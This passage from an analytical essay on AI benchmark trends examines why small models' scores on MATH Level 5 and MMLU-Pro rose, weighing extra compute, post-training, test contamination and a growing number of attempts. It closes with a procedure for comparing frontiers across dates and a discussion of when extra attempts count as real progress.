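Here x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, φ(t) is a smooth time trend, and g(t) is 0 early on and 1 later. The last term lets the benefit of size change over time. These are the results for a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Estimate | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98-quantile, early | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.98-quantile, late | 0.94 | 0.52 |
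| Size effect, early | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Size effect, late | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The late size effect in log-odds is larger on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro, but models scoring 0.94 on MATH Level 5 have little room to improve, so a small increase in x would raise the MMLU-Pro score almost three times as much as the MATH Level 5 score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models have nearly caught up on math but not on knowledge. The early and late values come from the two ends of the time range, where a fitted trend is least certain.

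The model holds parameter count fixed but not training compute, and small models now train on far more text. Llama-2-13B used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, while the slightly larger Qwen2.5-14B used about 1.5 × 10²⁴. Mertens and colleagues estimated that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds on MMLU-Pro. The boundary rose by 1.8, so extra compute could explain a little under half of that improvement.

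Two of Zhang and colleagues' results appear to conflict. When they plot MATH Level 5 scores against compute, the boundary rises mainly at high compute, yet their size-and-time model shows a very large gain for small models. Both can be true because a recent model can have few parameters and still be at the high end of the compute range.

### Weighing the explanations for the math gains

More attempts can't explain the boundary's rise from 0.03 to 0.94. Early on, about 98% of 13-billion-parameter models scored 0.03 or less. Even if every later score were the best of 27 private attempts, the boundary would rise by only 1.1 standard deviations of the original scores. Extra compute probably helped, but the boundary rose by 6.2 in log-odds, more than three times its rise on MMLU-Pro.

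Better post-training is the most likely main cause of the frontier's movement. Later models exceeded the old boundary most clearly on MATH Level 5, which is also one of the two benchmarks where derivative models improve most on their base models. Reasoning training produced a large jump on the same test between GPT-4o and o1.

Training on similar questions, or on the test itself, is harder to rule out because the MATH questions have been public since 2021. Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in a newer math competition, AIME 2025, by checking whether models released after the competition scored higher on it than their results on another test, MATH-500, would predict. Across 90 models, they scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This is mildly reassuring about AIME 2025, but it doesn't rule out contamination in MATH Level 5, because every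 model in the comparison came out after MATH-500 and could have trained on its questions.

In a broader check, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results major developers publicise with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. That difference is less than three months of progress at the frontier and could be due to chance. So tuning to popular tests probably doesn't explain most of the general trend, though it could still have a large effect on a single benchmark.

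By the third period that Zhang and colleagues studied, the boundaries on the older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had stopped rising, and more compute brought little or no gain on any benchmark except MMLU. The researchers suspect that the tests were too old or badly contaminated. If a frontier jumps and then flattens across all compute levels, that is a reason to retest the top models on new questions before crediting the jump to better methods.

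### A procedure for comparing two dates

1. Choose m or τ before looking at the scores, and use the same value at both dates. The smaller sample limits the choice.
2. Compare models at the same training compute, using the same definition of compute, test questions and number of answers per question.
3. Hold the mix of developers constant, either by using only developers present at both dates or by reweighting the later sample to match the earlier one.
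4. Count the models and base models at each compute level and date. Check whether the database's coverage has changed, since Epoch AI warns that the true number of models well below the frontier could easily be four times its projections.
5. Convert both the raw and the adjusted rise into compute with the same slope, and publish both.

Suppose the number of models at 10²⁴ FLOP in the running example grows from 20 to 200, and better methods raise the mean from 0.50 to 0.53.

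| Measure | First year | Second year | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best observed score | 0.649 | 0.750 | 10-fold |
| Expected best of five | 0.593 | 0.623 | 2-fold |

The true gain is twofold, and the remaining factor of five comes from having more models. The adjustment is right on average, but with only 20 models in the first year, the typical error in the best-of-five comparison is about 0.026, almost as large as the rise of 0.03. With so few models at a single compute level, an analyst can't distinguish a twofold gain from none, and needs to combine several levels or wait for more data.

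A change in the mix of developers can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Suppose laboratories average 0.54 and hobbyists 0.46, and the laboratories' share of models falls from a half to a tenth. The overall average drops by 0.032, which looks like a halving of efficiency even though neither group got worse.

Even the adjusted frontier will rise if developers start running more private attempts for each model they release.

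### When more attempts are progress

One could object that the adjustment removes a real improvement. If 200 teams now work at a compute level where 20 did before, the world has a better model as a result, and anyone who can download it benefits. The growth in the number of teams may itself result from progress, since open base models and better tools have made it much cheaper to try things.

The raw frontier is the right measure for buyers and legislators, who care about the best model that exists, however many attempts it took.

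A rise in the best result that comes only from more attempts doesn't help a laboratory that can afford five runs, because other teams' attempts don't improve its odds unless it can copy what they learned. A forecaster also can't use that rise to judge how fast methods are improving. Going from 20 models to 200 raised the expected best by 0.88 standard deviations, but raising it by the same amount again would take about 4,000 models. A forecaster who mistakes the first rise for better methods will expect it to continue at the same pace.

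The total compute used across all attempts also matters. If all 200 models are new base models, developers have used ten times as much compute in total to get what looks like a fivefold saving. In the running example, they would have gained more by training larger models, because ten times as much compute per model raises scores by 0.10, while ten times as many models raises the best score by only 0.07. With derivatives, they would gain more from extra attempts, because fine-tuning an existing base model usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.
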